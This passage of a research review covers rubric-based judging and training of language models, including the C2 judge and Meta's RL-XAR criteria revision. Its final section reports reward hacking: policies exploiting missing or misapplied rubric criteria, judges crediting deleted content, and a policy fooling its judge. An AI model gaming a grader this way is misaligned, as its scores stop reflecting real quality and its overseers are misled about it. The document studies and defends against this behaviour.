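|---|---|---|
| Trained without rubrics | 55.0 | 74.7 |
| The same judge, given self-written rubrics | 52.8 | 75.6 |
| The same judge, given rubrics from Qwen3-32B | 70.4 | 78.4 |
| C2 | 58.3 | 78.5 |

C2 gained more than three points with either model. With Qwen3-8B, it matched the result of using rubrics from a model four times as large. With the weaker Tulu3-8B, better rubrics from an outside source helped far more than C2 did. C2 uses about 2.5 times as much text per judgment as the comparison judge. It still scored around two points higher when the comparison judge used the same amount of text by voting over multiple runs.

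Kawabata and Sugawara tested the judge's resistance to bad rubrics by varying the mix of high- and low-rated ones. When the share of low-rated rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the Qwen3 version of C2 fell from 76% to 70%, while the comparison judge, which trusted every rubric, fell from 73% to 52%. With Tulu3, C2 fell from 51% to 46% and the comparison judge from 53% to 39%. When most rubrics were good, the Tulu3 version of C2 did slightly worse than the comparison judge because it rejected some useful rubrics, so a judge has to be fairly capable for its rejections to be worthwhile.

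Removing parts of the method showed that the judge's training mattered slightly more than the generator's. The Qwen3 version averaged 83.5% on three of the benchmarks. This fell to 82.0% with an untrained generator, to 81.2% with a judge that couldn't reject rubrics, and to 80.7% when the team trained both parts without misleading examples.

### Meta: criteria that always preferred the machine's text

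In September 2026, Meta researchers reported a case where generated criteria were consistently wrong. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), the researchers removed a section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from published computer science papers and had a language model write a replacement of about the same length. Other language models then compared the two versions. Without a rubric, these judges preferred the AI text in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged.

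The team then had GPT-5.6 write grading criteria for each task, which they treated as the standard rubric method. The AI text scored higher every time under these criteria, which tended to reward breadth and fluent prose and to penalize deliberate omissions. For example, an introduction that mentions every result gets full marks for coverage, even though a good author might save most of them for later.

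Meta's remedy, called RL-XAR, revises the instructions that the rubric generator follows rather than editing each rubric. Using pairs of expert and AI passages, it revises the instructions until the rubrics score the expert passages higher. The team then trains a policy on the new rubrics, looks for weaknesses in the policy's writing, and repeats the process. In an early check with sections from 13 papers, seven rounds of revision moved the expert text from 4.2 points below the AI text to 2.76 points above it on papers held out from the revision.

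The method assumes that the published section is the better one. That is plausible for good papers, but any habit that distinguishes experts from language models could become a criterion, even if it doesn't improve the text. Testing on held-out papers doesn't rule this out, because the same habit would appear there.

Meta trained Qwen3.5-27B this way on 2,243 paper sections. On a scale where the human text scores 10, the trained model scored 9.6 under the least favorable of three learned rubrics. On Wikipedia articles, the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9.

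In 38 human judgments, people compared the trained model's writing with that of the same model before training. Researchers judging sections written for their own papers preferred the trained model 16 times out of 18, and readers of short stories preferred it 19 times out of 20. These results are too lopsided to be chance, but neither comparison included expert writing or a policy trained on the original rubrics, so they don't show how much the revised criteria contributed. Novaknown reported that nobody outside Meta had yet tested the method.

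### How policies exploit each fault

A benchmark counts a faulty rubric as one wrong verdict. In training, the policy can find the fault and use it thousands of times.

The clearest case came from missing criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a medical policy's answers became more complete but worse overall. The researchers found this decline, which the rubric score couldn't have shown, by comparing answers on qualities that the rubric barely covered.

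One outside benchmark isn't enough to compare policies. In *ARES*, the reference-answer policy scored highest of the four on HealthBench, but on IFEval it scored less than a third as much as the policy that learned from a judge without a rubric.

Misapplied criteria are harder to detect, because a person reading the rubric will find nothing wrong with it. In *MetaRubric*'s tests, judges gave credit for content that the researchers had deleted, which shows how easily a policy could earn points for things it never wrote, and a policy did fool its judge in Echo-N1's early runs.

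The defenses in this section have been only partly tested against such behavior. *AdaRubric* rejects any agent run that scores below a minimum on any dimension, since a run that scores 5 for searching, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning can still have a good weighted average. This filter raised the trained agent's success rate from 25.2% to 27.8%. C2 also improved policies, by 2.7 to 6 points on AlpacaEval 2. But both results come from DPO on preference pairs collected beforehand, so the policy could not search for weaknesses in the judge.

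Meta's method faces that problem more directly, because its policy trains by reinforcement learning and the team rewrites the rubrics between rounds. Scoring the policy under three learned rubrics also makes it harder for the policy to score well by exploiting the wording of one. But all three come from the same procedure, and Meta's researchers acknowledge that the rubrics may still favor Meta's own model.
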